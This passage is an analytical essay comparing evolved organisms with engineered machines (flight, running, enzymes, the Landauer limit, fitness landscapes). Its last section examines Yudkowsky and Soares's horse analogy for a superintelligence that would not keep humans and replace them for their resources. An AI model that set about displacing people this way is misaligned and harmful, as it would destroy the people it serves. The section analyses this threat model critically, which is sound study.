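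The result changes again if efficiency is measured earlier in the process. By some estimates, plants convert as much as 28% of the energy in sunlight into chemical energy in ATP, a larger share than an ordinary solar panel converts into electricity. But most of that energy is lost or used as the plant makes sugar and keeps itself alive. Comparing ATP with electricity is also less informative than comparing two fuels, because ATP is useful to a plant and electricity to a factory.

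Plants also did not evolve to maximise the measure used in this comparison. Blankenship and colleagues point out that selection favours plants that reproduce, not plants that maximise the yield of a field, where competing with neighbours for light is often wasteful. Breeders, too, have selected for the part of the crop that people eat. A solar panel can't copy itself or make as wide a variety of substances as a plant can. A published reply, *Shedding Light on Solar Fuel Efficiencies* (2011), warned that relying on a single figure of merit could lead people to choose a technology too early.

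Solar panels have improved since then, and good commercial ones now convert about 23% of sunlight. At that efficiency, the same calculation gives 12 to 14% with the voltage losses and about 17% without them.

| Comparison | Earlier figure | With 2025 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Solar fuel against crops, over a year | 10 times better (2011) | 12 to 17 times better |
| Panel against water plant, payback from price | 8,000 times worse | 5,500 times worse |
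| Chip against brain, energy (with tenfold allowance) | 30 times worse | 6 times worse |
| Chip against brain, manufacture (no allowance) | 600,000 times worse | 130,000 times worse |

The corrected gaps in energy use are a factor of about 20 to 35 for dialysis, less than 20 for hearts and about 6 for computing. Christiano's typical figure of 100 to 1,000 looks too high, and only the eye clearly supports it. The gaps also vary more than he thought, which weakens the case that they reflect one underlying quantity. Engineers remain very far behind in manufacturing, even if one allows a factor of 100 for the exchange rate.

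### Flight

The research group AI Impacts set out to make such comparisons more systematically. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* lists 32 candidate tasks, from jumping and balancing to producing light. For each task, the group wanted to know how long engineers took to go from half of evolution's best performance to matching it, and then to doubling it. It also planned to ask how efficient the first machines to match evolution were, and how closely their designs resembled the organism's. If the answers were similar across many tasks, the group would expect artificial minds to follow the same pattern.

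The project's most developed results concern flight. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines on two measures. The first is distance flown per unit of energy, which favours very small flyers. The second multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, to account for the weight a heavy plane has to move.

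| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.086 to 0.16 | 32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |

When efficiency takes mass into account, the albatross is 2 to 8 times as efficient as the 747, the best of the nine machines. The 747 is more efficient than the butterfly by this measure, and it flies about 20 times as fast as the albatross. When only distance counts, the butterfly is 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient as the best machine. *Flights of wonder*, which announced the results, summarised them as "Evolution mostly won."

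AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) calls the butterfly figures very rough estimates, based on confusing information from a few papers. Some researchers studied the insects' flight by sticking plasticine to dead butterflies to give them the right weight and balance. AI Impacts also left out the energy that butterflies and albatrosses take from the wind, which albatrosses depend on heavily.

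In October 2022, an update to the AI Impacts (2020) results added the Zephyr S, which scored 111.7 kg·m/J, far above the albatross. AI Impacts reversed its earlier conclusion and judged that engineers now beat evolution on this measure. The calculation divides the 56,000 kilometres the aircraft covered on its record flight by the roughly 37,600 kilojoules its 24 kilograms of batteries store, which gives 1,490 metres per kilojoule. Multiplying this by the aircraft's mass of 75 kilograms gives the published score.

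But this counts a single battery charge for the entire flight. As AALTO's *SOLAR-POWERED FLIGHT AND PAYLOAD* explains, the aircraft recharges its batteries from sunlight every day. AI Impacts gives the length of the flight as 26 days, but that was roughly the previous record. The US Army statement that it quotes gives 1,500 flight hours, or about 62 days. If the Zephyr used a full charge each night, it flew about 24 metres per kilojoule and scored

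$$\frac{111.7}{62} \approx 1.8 \text{ kg·m/J}$$

The true score is probably lower, because the motors also used solar power directly during the day.

If the original figure leaves out the sunlight the Zephyr uses, as it leaves out the wind the albatross uses, the score measures endurance rather than efficiency. A Zephyr stayed up for more than 67 days in 2025, and at the same speed it would have scored higher just by staying up longer. With the correction, the best machine roughly matches the albatross when mass is counted, and the butterfly regains its lead of several thousandfold on distance alone.

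AI Impacts treats all of these results as weak evidence because the sample is small and most of the machines were not designed to maximise either measure. The paramotor in the full list, for example, was flown to set a record open only to paramotors. Still, the gap in energy use for flight is less than one order of magnitude, which fits the corrected pattern for dialysis and computing better than Christiano's original one.

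### Running

Christiano gave no calculation for the locomotion row of his table, and at least one measurement contradicts that row. A walking robot called Ranger covered 65 kilometres in 31 hours on one battery charge. Burden and colleagues report that it used half as much energy as a walking human, for the same weight and distance. But the track was smooth, and a small rock could have tripped the robot.

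Burden and colleagues conclude that animals beat legged robots of every size on range, agility and robustness. They asked whether this is because animals have better parts. *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024) gives the figures.

| Part | Animal | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stored energy (kWh/kg) | Fat: 6.7 | Battery: 0.2; petrol: 2.7 |
| Sustained power supply (kW/kg) | Metabolism: 1.2 | Battery: 10.9; petrol engine: 0.2 |
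| Power of muscle or motor (W/kg) | 50 to 350 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Peak torque (N·m/kg) | 6 to 133 | 14 to 164 |
| Strength for its density (kPa·m³/kg) | Bone: 85 | Carbon fibre: 516 |
| Connections between neurons | $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ | $10^7$ to $2.6 \times 10^8$ |

Animals clearly lead in stored energy and in the size of their neural networks. The main article gives fat a 50-fold energy advantage over batteries, but the figures in the table make it about 33-fold. Motors can turn more than 90% of their energy into movement, compared with about 30% for muscle, which reduces fat's advantage in work per kilogram to roughly 11-fold. In most other respects, the robot's parts are as good or better.

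Burden and colleagues therefore blame the way engineers combine the parts. They imagine a cyborg that burns fat and has carbon-fibre bones, the best muscles and a huge neural network, and suspect that nobody could yet make it run as well as an animal. This is a guess, since they did not build or simulate such a runner.

A newer robot gives their explanation some support. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 36-kilogram robot called BP2. Designers usually make a robot's legs as light as possible, although cheetahs and greyhounds have heavy ones. Tao and colleagues instead made use of the legs' inertia. Each swinging leg pushes on the others through the body, much as two pendulum clocks fall into step by pushing on each other through a shared beam. In their model of a robot running at 10 metres per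 second, reversing the swing of one thigh took 2.5 times the torque its motor could supply, and the motion of the other parts helped make up the difference.

BP2 reached 10.74 metres per second outdoors and 13.2 on a treadmill. The outdoor run made it the first legged robot to exceed 10 metres per second. By the formula Tao and colleagues use for mammals, a typical mammal of the same weight can reach about 16.6, so BP2 runs at about 65% of that speed outdoors and 80% on a treadmill.

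### Which tasks people compare

Animals beat machines at running partly because Burden and colleagues define running as movement by intermittent contact between limbs and the ground, which excludes wheels. If the task were to carry a person 100 kilometres along a road as fast as possible, a small car would beat every animal.

Christiano started mainly from organs and asked how well engineers could replace them, which also favours the organism. But his method can favour engineers too, because some organs have no artificial version to compare. As he points out, a replacement organ that was 100 times less efficient would often be useless to a patient, so few people try to make one. Nobody understands some of the liver's functions well enough to copy them. The largest gaps between organs and machines may therefore be missing from his table.

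Nearly all of AI Impacts' 32 tasks are things that organisms do, so the list leaves out much of what only engineers have managed. The Irish Times' *A natural challenge to human designs* gives examples, drawing on *Cats' Paws and Catapults* by the biologist Steven Vogel. Wheels on axles, metal parts and long ropes made of short fibres are rare or absent in nature. Metal bends under a heavy load and keeps its new shape, so a factory can press a sheet of it into a car door, whereas an organism has to form a bone's material and shape at the same time.

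Rough ground may explain why no horse has wheels, but not why no fish has a propeller, which would often work better than fins. Most engines run on a difference in temperature, and an animal's body is too evenly warm for that. No known organism sends messages by radio. Biologists reported in 2013 that young planthoppers have toothed gears that keep their hind legs in step when they jump, so the article goes slightly too far in saying that nature has no counterpart to gears.

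We can't give a ratio for tasks like these, because organisms can't do them at all. We also can't give one for growing from a single cell, which organisms do and no machine can. An average over the tasks that both can do therefore leaves out the greatest successes of each.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of task. An animal that wastes energy may starve, so selection has favoured efficiency. Engineers have often had cheap fuel and customers who cared more about speed, so airlines cross oceans with 747s rather than with aircraft as efficient and slow as an albatross.

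## How much room biology leaves for a better designer

Comparing organisms with today's machines measures how good human engineers are, but how much a far better designer could add depends on how close organisms already are to the best possible designs. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the physics of computing, thinks they are very close. In a 2022 comment on *The computational complexity of progress*, an essay that mentions the "inside-out" human retina as an oddity of evolution, he wrote that evolution "reliably finds pareto optimal designs".

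A design is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody can improve it on one measure without making it worse on another. Cannell wrote that cells operate close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and that eyes reach optical and quantum limits, since they can detect single photons. He added that brains operate near various physical limits and are "probably" close to Pareto-optimal too. In *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, Noosphere89 (2022) then asked other readers about the stronger claim that organisms come within an order of magnitude of the best possible performance.

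Being Pareto-optimal is a weak property when designs are judged on many measures. Suppose a workshop draws up 1,000 bicycle designs, and each gets a random, independent score on every measure. If speed is the only measure, one design is Pareto-optimal. On average, that number rises to about seven with two measures, 29 with three and 765 with ten. An organism has to do dozens of things, so it could be Pareto-optimal without being outstanding at any of them.

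The claim is more informative when researchers fix a few measures in advance. A commenter called DirectedEvolution cites a study that compared the shapes of swimming bacteria on how efficiently they swim, how well they follow chemical signals and how few resources they take to build. All but two of the species had Pareto-optimal shapes on those three measures. That is good evidence for Cannell's view of bacterial shapes, but it isn't evidence about eyes or brains.

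### The Landauer limit

A device that erases one bit must release at least this much heat:

$$E_{\min} = kT\ln 2$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the limit is $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Erasing a bit halves the number of states the memory could be in, which reduces its disorder. By the second law of thermodynamics, disorder elsewhere must increase by at least as much, usually through the release of heat.

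Cells store and copy information without deliberately erasing any, but Cannell points out that copying a value into a memory erases whatever was there before. When a cell adds a letter to a strand of RNA, it takes one molecule from a random mixture and fixes it in a definite place, which removes disorder from the mixture.

Cells pay for such steps with ATP. Cannell puts the energy in one molecule of ATP at about $10^{-19}$ joules, some 30 times the limit, and argues that this is roughly the least a reliable operation can use. A simple rule supports him. If an energy barrier $E$ holds a bit in place, the chance that heat upsets it is roughly

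$$e^{-E/kT}$$

At the Landauer limit, the chance of error is a half, so the bit carries no information. At $10^{-19}$ joules, the chance is about one in 14 billion. DirectedEvolution objected that cells make many errors when they copy DNA into RNA, so there might be room to improve. But by the same rule linking energy to error rate, even an error rate of one in 100,000 needs half of $10^{-19}$ joules, so a better designer could save little on each operation.

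Cannell also applied the limit to whole cells. An *E. coli* bacterium uses about $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$ watts and takes 2,400 seconds to copy itself. That much energy can erase at most $10^{11}$ bits, and published estimates of the information in a bacterium run from $10^{11}$ to $10^{13}$. A commenter called Algon thought those estimates absurd because they count the exact position of every atom, and a working cell does not need most of that detail. Cannell conceded that the estimates were too high, but only by one or a few orders of magnitude.

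A rough count suggests that one or two orders of magnitude is about right. An *E. coli* cell contains some 3 million protein molecules of about 300 amino acids each. Choosing each amino acid from 20 possibilities takes 4.3 bits, so the proteins need about 4 billion bits. If we count only the proteins, the cell uses about 30 times the minimum energy. A physics paper that another commenter found gives a factor of six. By either estimate, nobody could build a copy of a bacterium that ran on a thousandth of the energy.

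The Landauer limit does not constrain how fast a cell divides, how strong its walls are or what it is made of. It also sets no minimum energy for steps that a machine can run backwards, because they erase nothing. Above all, it does not restrict how many erasures a job requires. Two circuits can add the same numbers with very different numbers of parts, so Cannell distinguishes the efficiency of the parts from the efficiency of the circuit. He says that he mostly left circuits aside. A designer who could do a job with a tenth of the operations would save nine-tenths of the energy, even if every part was already at the limit.

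### Eyes and brains

A light-sensitive cell that responds to one photon cannot respond to less light, so the eye has reached a physical limit on that measure. But the eye misses most of the photons that enter it. It also has to form a sharp image, which is a separate task with its own limits.

The dispute about the retina is harder to settle. In humans, the nerve cells lie in front of the light-sensitive cells, so light has to pass through them, whereas in octopuses they lie behind. Cannell argues that the human arrangement saves space and lets the retina compress images before sending them down the optic nerve. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, quoted the paper Cannell relied on, according to which the saving is greatest in small eyes and the octopus's arrangement may be better in large ones. Steiner added that neither arrangement is a big mistake, let alone one of an order of magnitude.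 Even if the octopus's arrangement is better in large eyes, a designer would gain little by turning the human retina round.

How much more energy-efficient a designer could make the brain depends on how many operations it performs per second, which nobody knows. Carlsmith estimated between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$. Since the brain runs on 20 watts, each operation would use between 70,000 and 700 million times the Landauer limit. Suppose that an operation involves about 300 erasures, and that each needs 30 times the limit to be reliable. The brain would then use seven or eight times the practical minimum if it performs $10^{17}$ operations per second, and about 75,000 times the minimum if it performs $10^{13}$.

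Cannell argues that nerve signals swing by about 100 millivolts, while heat alone produces about 20 millivolts of noise. That swing is close to the limit for a single charged particle, but a nerve impulse moves many millions of them. An anonymous commenter added that nerve cells are slow and often fail to fire, so a smaller machine without errors might do the same work. They also noted that a brain cannot draw a gigawatt for a harder problem. For someone with plenty of electricity, the ability to draw more power may matter more than efficiency at 20 watts.

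### Best for a cell, or best possible

In the best-known reply to Cannell, Steiner pointed out that no animal gets energy from its food by nuclear fusion. He said this put animals about 11 orders of magnitude from the best use of matter, but the true gap is smaller. Burning a kilogram of sugar releases about 17 million joules, and fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 40 million times as much. Even turning a kilogram of matter entirely into energy would release only about 5 billion times as much as burning the sugar. A gap of seven or eight orders of magnitude is still enough to support Steiner's point.

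Cannell answered that fusion may be impossible for a cell-sized machine that assembles itself from common elements, and that he had been talking about eyes, brains and the computations that cells perform. Steiner replied that the question was whether biology finds the global maximum. Both are right. Cells cannot make a fusion reactor or a jet engine, so an organism may be the best that cells can build and still fall far short of the best that physics allows.

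Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, made the same point about solar fuel. He estimated that engineers using the best solar cells, which convert 39% of sunlight, can store about ten times as much of the energy as a plant does at its peak. Byrnes expected the objection that evolution has to build its solar collector from biological materials, and said that this was exactly his point.

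Cannell restricts his claim to biological goals and excludes human uses of biology. He wants to rule out artificial cells that do everything a living cell does, but many times better. He argues that if cells are Pareto-optimal, only ordinary bioengineering remains. DirectedEvolution replied that nobody needs a tiny machine to do everything *E. coli* does. A more useful question is whether a tiny machine could make biodiesel more efficiently than a genetically engineered bacterium. The machine could drop any ability that did not help with that task.

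Steiner proposed the narrower claim that particular functions of a cell are near a local optimum if they mattered enough for selection to protect them from mutation. No small change to the DNA would improve such a function. The condition excludes functions like making vitamin C, which humans lost because their ancestors got enough from food and the gene decayed. This version fits the evidence better than Cannell's, and it leaves room for a designer to make large changes and to repair whatever selection neglected.

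### A single peak that takes too long to climb

Selection may also fail to find the best design that cells could build. Biologists picture its search as a walk over a *fitness landscape*, in which each possible genome's height is its fitness and genomes one mutation apart are neighbours. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) distinguishes two ways a step-by-step climb can fail. It can get stuck on a low peak or, in the less well-known case, take exponentially long to reach any peak, even if there is only one.

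Suppose a genome has $n$ positions, each either 0 or 1, and useful mutations spread one at a time. If each position has a better state whatever the others are, the climb takes at most $n$ steps. It can take far longer if the better state depends on the other positions. Suppose that, with three positions, fitness rises in this order:

$$000,\ 001,\ 011,\ 010,\ 110,\ 111,\ 101,\ 100$$

The only peak is 100, which is one mutation away from 000. But a population that starts at 000 and always takes the smallest improvement will pass through all eight genomes. Each additional position doubles the length of the route, so a route through 60 positions has more than $10^{18}$ steps.

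Real populations do not seek out the smallest improvement, and one that took improvements at random would soon find a short cut here. The computer scientist Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, showed that other landscapes are less forgiving. Each has a single peak, and from every genome there is an uphill route to it of at most $n$ steps. Yet a population that starts at random and takes random improvements will almost certainly need at least

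$$e^{c\,n^{1/3}}$$

steps, where $c$ is a positive constant. This grows faster than any power of $n$, though more slowly than a full exponential such as $2^n$.

Even a population that takes the largest available improvement at every step can take too long to reach a peak. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, describe later work by Kaznatcheev on single-peaked landscapes where this happens. In one example with only 120 positions, a population that made one improvement every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak.

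Unlike natural selection, a designer can choose a different search method. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes a large class of single-peaked landscapes on which taking random improvements is fast, but always taking the largest improvement can take exponentially long. A designer that understood how the positions interact might not need to climb at all. In the three-position example, it could go straight to 100.

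However, probably no designer could quickly find a peak in every landscape. Kaznatcheev also studied landscapes in which each position interacts with two others. From some starting points, every uphill route is exponentially long. No fast method can find even a local peak in all of these landscapes unless a whole class of search problems turns out to be easy, which most computer scientists doubt. That limit would apply to a superintelligence as much as to selection, although a superintelligence could still settle for a very good design below the peak.

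These results are mathematics about possible landscapes, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature or, if they do, whether they are common. The measurements so far are mixed. In one bacterial gene, five mutations together make a bacterium highly resistant to an antibiotic. They can occur in 120 orders, but every step increases resistance in only 18 of those. Researchers mapped a much larger landscape, for the enzyme DHFR, and found many peaks, but most populations could easily reach the high ones.

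Kaznatcheev prefers to think of organisms as always having more room to adapt, and points out that *E. coli* in a long laboratory experiment were still improving after 50,000 generations, though by smaller and smaller amounts. A population can be an astronomical number of steps from a fitness peak even if those steps would add almost no fitness in total. The result undermines the assumption that organisms have reached a peak, but it doesn't show how far below it they are.

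### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Cannell advises that if you think you have found a design flaw in an organism, you are probably wrong. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), which updates a 2009 chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg, turns a similar suspicion into a test for proposed improvements to the human body. Anyone who proposes an improvement has to explain why people have not already evolved it. Without a good explanation, we should expect the change to have a hidden drawback. Bostrom and his colleagues accept three kinds of explanation.

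The trade-offs that shaped a trait may have changed since it evolved. The brain uses a large share of the body's energy, about 60% in newborns. A brain that used even more could have been fatal to a hunter-gatherer's child, but many people today would gladly eat more for more mental energy.

People may also want something that selection does not favour. Contraceptives, for example, let people control when they have children, but humans unsurprisingly did not evolve a switch that turns off reproduction.

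Finally, selection may have been unable to produce the trait. Our ancestors might have been better off without an appendix, since appendicitis could kill them. But a smaller appendix seems to become infected more easily, so selection could not remove it gradually, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one step. Selection has not produced some other traits because cells cannot make the materials or because there has not been enough time.

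Natural selection can take much longer to spread a beneficial mutation than Bostrom and colleagues say, which strengthens their case. They say that a recessive mutation with a 0.1% advantage takes 9,200 generations to rise from 0.01% of the population to half. That is right if each copy of the mutation gives a 0.1% advantage. But a recessive mutation helps only animals with two copies, which are extremely rare at first, so it would take about 10 million generations.

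The test can also give people a reason to be careful. Saving energy was only one reason our ancestors needed sleep, and nobody fully understands sleep's other functions. Bostrom and colleagues therefore would not approve drugs that keep people awake on the energy argument alone, even though that argument might make the drugs seem to pass the test.

Bostrom and Sandberg designed their test of proposed human enhancements for people with present or near-future technology, whom they compare to a mediocre technician working on a great engineer's car. The technician could not have designed the car but may be able to fit better tyres for ice. With more advanced technology, they write, it becomes more reasonable to expect to improve on evolution's designs. A superintelligent designer might understand sleep well enough to predict the harm from sleeping less, and then it would not need to infer that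 harm from the fact that evolution has not shortened sleep.

### Enzymes and the diffusion limit

Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, provide a more direct test of Cannell's claim, because physics sets a clear limit on them. If $S$ is the concentration of the molecule that an enzyme works on, one copy of the enzyme typically carries out this many reactions per second:

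$$v = \frac{k_{cat}\,S}{K_M + S}$$

Here $k_{cat}$ is the enzyme's top speed, and $K_M$ is the concentration at which it runs at half that speed. When the molecule is scarce, the rate is about $(k_{cat}/K_M)\,S$, so $k_{cat}/K_M$ measures how well the enzyme works at low concentrations. It cannot exceed the *diffusion limit*, the rate at which the molecules drift into the enzyme. BioNumbers' *Enzymes for Which kcat/Km Is Close to the Diffusion-Controlled Limit* gives this limit as $10^8$ to $10^9$ per molar per second. It quotes a textbook's claim that many enzymes come close to the limit and have achieved "catalytic perfection".

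The textbook's examples are unusual. In *The moderately efficient enzyme*, Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011) collected published figures for several thousand enzymes and found that the average $k_{cat}/K_M$ is about $10^5$, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times below the limit. About 60% of the values lie between $10^3$ and $10^6$, according to BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes*.

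Many enzymes are not more efficient partly for physical reasons, because small molecules give an enzyme little to bind to. Weak selection seems to matter too. Enzymes in secondary metabolism, which makes substances that cells can often do without, are on average about 30 times slower than those in the central reactions that keep a cell alive. Bar-Even and colleagues think evolution, in nature or in a laboratory, could make many enzymes more efficient.

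The gap is only in speed. A faster enzyme might bind the wrong molecules more often, or it might bring no benefit because another step in the chain is slower. A typical enzyme could be far from the physical limit and still be Pareto-optimal. However, the difference between central and secondary metabolism counts against that reading. If selection is too weak to improve an enzyme, a designer may be able to speed it up without making anything else worse. In a population of 10,000, for example, a mutation with an advantage of one in a million is hardly more likely to spread than one with no advantage.

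### A shorter route for tobacco

Cannell mentions having seen papers on the apparent inefficiency of a key enzyme in photosynthesis. He was probably thinking of rubisco, which captures carbon dioxide but sometimes takes up oxygen instead, producing a toxic compound called glycolate. Plants recycle glycolate by *photorespiration*, a long series of reactions that uses energy and releases some of the captured carbon dioxide.

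In 2019, Paul South and colleagues reported field trials of tobacco with a redesigned route for glycolate. They added genes that let the plant break glycolate down inside the chloroplasts, where it forms, and reduced the amount that escaped into the old route. The most successful design used genes from a pumpkin and a green alga. Several lines with this design produced over 40% more biomass than ordinary tobacco.

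This gain, too, is on a single measure, biomass. A farmer who sells leaves wants more of it, but the trials did not test whether the plants would leave more descendants in the wild. Selection may have kept the old route because it has benefits there, such as protecting leaves under stress. Or selection may have been unable to make the change, because the new genes had to come from unrelated species and work together. The trials cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the extra biomass is useful to the farmer either way.

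In the discussion of Cannell's claim, ChristianKl gave a similar example of poplars that grow faster with genes from pumpkins and green algae, and suggested that algae have better photosynthesis because they have had more generations to improve it. Another commenter replied that algae might only have reached a different local optimum. Under either explanation, a designer who can combine useful parts that selection has found in different species may get a better plant than any of those species.

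### Enzymes designed by computer

Designing an enzyme from scratch is a harder test than moving genes between species. According to *Protein engineering*, researchers began doing this in the early 2000s, but their enzymes had only modest activity, partly because the models were too crude to place the important atoms correctly. Newly designed enzymes still tend to be less efficient than natural ones, according to *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis*, a review of enzyme engineering with AI.

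Some designed enzymes now come close. *Harnessing Conformational Dynamics and Computational Design to Generate Novel Enzymes* (Kamerlin, 2025) describes an enzyme for the Kemp elimination, a reaction that chemists use to test designs and that has no dedicated natural enzyme. Kamerlin's group put a new active site into an existing protein, then used a computer to choose a few variants to test.

| Enzyme | Top speed, $k_{cat}$ (per second) | $k_{cat}/K_M$ (per molar per second) |
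|---|---|---|
| Average natural enzyme | 10 | 100,000 |
| Kemp enzyme, first version | 10 | 5,000 |
| Kemp enzyme, improved version | 100 | 20,000 |
| Physical limit | $10^6$ to $10^7$ | $10^8$ to $10^9$ |

The improved version has ten times the top speed of an average natural enzyme but only a fifth of its $k_{cat}/K_M$. With these figures, the formula for $v$ implies that the designed enzyme is faster when the concentration of its target is above about 0.4 millimolar and slower below that. A chemical plant can supply as much of the target as needed, which a cell often cannot do. The comparison is loose because the enzymes carry out different reactions, and some reactions are easier to speed up than others.

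Designers have usually had to rely on a form of selection to improve their first designs. *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* reports that they compensate for slow initial enzymes by testing many variants and by *directed evolution*, repeated rounds of mutation and selection in the laboratory. *Interplay of stability and dynamics* (Bhattacharya, Adornato and colleagues, 2026) compares a highly efficient designed enzyme before and after two such rounds. The designers had planned for the moment of reaction but not for how the target first binds. Mutation and selection improved the enzyme partly by making a section near its entrance more flexible.

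A newer method called Riff-Diff is meant to get the design right first time. Technology Networks' *Faster, More Stable Enzymes Designed Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers in Graz tested only 35 sequences and obtained working enzymes for several types of reaction. These were much faster than earlier computer designs, and almost all kept their shape at 90°C or more. Most human enzymes would fail well below that temperature, but hot-spring microbes have enzymes that survive it. The designers therefore matched some of evolution's products in heat resistance but did not surpass them all.

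The clearest improvement on a natural enzyme came in July 2026. 张 (2026), in *总编辑圈点丨AI设计出合成RNA引导核酸酶，不仅能模仿自然，更能超越自然*, describes new versions of TnpB, a small enzyme that uses a strand of RNA to find and cut matching DNA. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions used an AI model that proposes sequences for a given protein shape, and restricted its choices using evidence about which parts of the enzyme evolution had preserved. In tests in bacteria, plants and human cells, many of the designs were as active as the natural enzyme, and some were more active. The structure of the most unusual design showed new contacts that help hold the RNA and DNA in place.

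These designers started from a natural protein and evolutionary data, so they built on what selection had already found. They reported higher activity, but an enzyme that cuts DNA more readily may also cut more of the wrong DNA. TnpB also didn't evolve to edit human genes. It comes from stretches of bacterial DNA that copy themselves around the genome, and it helps them persist. Some of the new versions work better for gene editing, but a bacterium that carried them might not leave more descendants as a result.

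## Whether a more capable designer would replace organisms with artefacts

A designer might be able to improve on an organism and still leave it alone, because somebody also has to want the improvement and pay for it. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the history of horses to argue that a superintelligence would not keep people around. The argument can be set out in five steps:

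1. Cars and other machines displaced most horses. The rest survived because they were still useful or because people liked them.
2. Artificial horses that were better by every human preference would have displaced even more.
3. A superintelligence could likewise find uses for the matter and energy humans need that it ranks above anything humans could do for it.
4. It would not care about humans in particular.
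5. Therefore it would not keep humans.

### How far horse numbers fell

Yudkowsky and Soares say the horse population fell by over 80% from a peak around 1910. They don't name a country, but the figure fits the counts for American farms in USDA's *Horses and Mules* and *2022 Census of Agriculture*. These counts include mules and donkeys.

| Year | Number on US farms (millions) | Change since 1920 |
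|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.1 | −5% |
| 1920 | 25.2 | |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −45% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −70% |
| 1959 | 3.0 | −88% |
| 2022 | 2.7 | −89% |

The combined number of horses and mules peaked around 1920, but USDA found about 19.8 million horses in both 1910 and 1920, so 1910 is a fair date for the peak in horses alone. Farms had under 3 million horses and mules together in 1959, so the number of horses must have fallen by at least 85%.

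The fall in horse numbers looks smaller if today's count includes horses kept off farms, such as in boarding stables and riding schools. The American Horse Council's total of 6.65 million is about a third of the number of horses on farms in 1910. Breeding for sport grew while working horses were disappearing. The American Horse Council Foundation reports that registrations of Thoroughbred foals rose from 2,000 a year in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s. But people's interest in horses also varies, and registrations in the main breeds fell by 55% between 2001 and 2022.

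The supplement also describes a "massive upsurge in death", for which the evidence is weaker. By Csorba's yearly figures, the number of horses and mules on farms fell by about 11.4 million between 1940 and 1958, while federally inspected plants slaughtered about 3.4 million for animal food. Few horses live beyond 30, so nearly every horse alive in 1920 would have died by 1959 anyway. Numbers fell mainly because farmers bred too few replacements, although slaughter hastened the fall after the Second World War. The cause of the decline matters for the analogy, because people having fewer children would be very different from people being killed.

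Europe's horse population fell much as America's did, by about 90% by the 1950s according to estimates cited in *Green Assets of Equines in the European Context*, but not all countries followed the same course. The United Nations' *Honoring a Timeless Partner* puts the world's horse population at about 60.8 million in 2023, and estimates that 112 million working horses, donkeys and mules support some 600 million people in low- and middle-income countries.

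The world total is uncertain. *Equid population dynamics in Mexico over five decades* compares Mexico's farm censuses with the UN food agency's figures. The censuses show a 76.5% fall in horses, donkeys and mules between 1970 and 2022, while the agency's figures show a 4.5% rise. The censuses cover only farms, which may explain part of the gap, but the agency estimated its 2022 figure to fill in missing data. The first premise is therefore well supported for America and Europe, but not for the world.

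### What a replacement has to beat

For an artefact to replace an organism, a better design must exist and the designer must find it. The design must also be better by the chooser's own preference ordering, and by enough to pay for the change. Suppose an organism does work worth $v_o$ a year and costs $c_o$ a year to keep. An artefact does work worth $v_a$ and costs $c_a$ to run. Buying it and changing over costs $F$, and it lasts $T$ years. Ignoring interest and resale, somebody who already has the organism gains by switching only if

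$$v_a - c_a - \frac{F}{T} > v_o - c_o$$

The cost of raising the organism does not appear, because the owner has already paid it.

Suppose a mule does $300 of work a year and costs $200 to keep. A tractor could do the same work for $100 a year in running costs, but it costs $2,000 to buy and lasts ten years, which adds $200 a year. The farmer makes $100 a year with the mule and nothing with the tractor, so the farmer keeps the mule. On a farm with four times as much work, the farmer would make $400 a year with four mules and $600 with one tractor, because the tractor's purchase price stays the same, so the farmer switches.

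This is roughly what happened. Csorba cites a 1943 study in which tractors cut the operating cost per acre of some jobs by up to half. But growers with only a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually couldn't afford a tractor and its implements. In 1954, 17% of American farms still had horses or mules but no tractor.

Machines that could do only some of a horse's jobs increased the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade but needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, and collapsed only once engines could do nearly everything a horse did. A superintelligence with good robots would be more like those later engines than like the railways, although people who expect AI to increase the demand for human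 work can point to the railways as a precedent.

In one respect, a superintelligence could meet these conditions more easily than a maker of artificial horses could. It would not need to build an artificial human, just as tractors replaced horses without resembling them. It would only need to prefer some other use for the land, food and sunlight that people live on. The limits to improving on biology therefore matter less for replacing people than for copying what an organism does.

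The resources needed to switch from organisms to machines matter more. Organisms' largest advantage over machines is in manufacturing, and a new superintelligence would start with billions of people already grown, who can repair themselves and use existing tools. For a while, employing them might take fewer resources than replacing them. How long that lasted would depend on how quickly the superintelligence could make robots.

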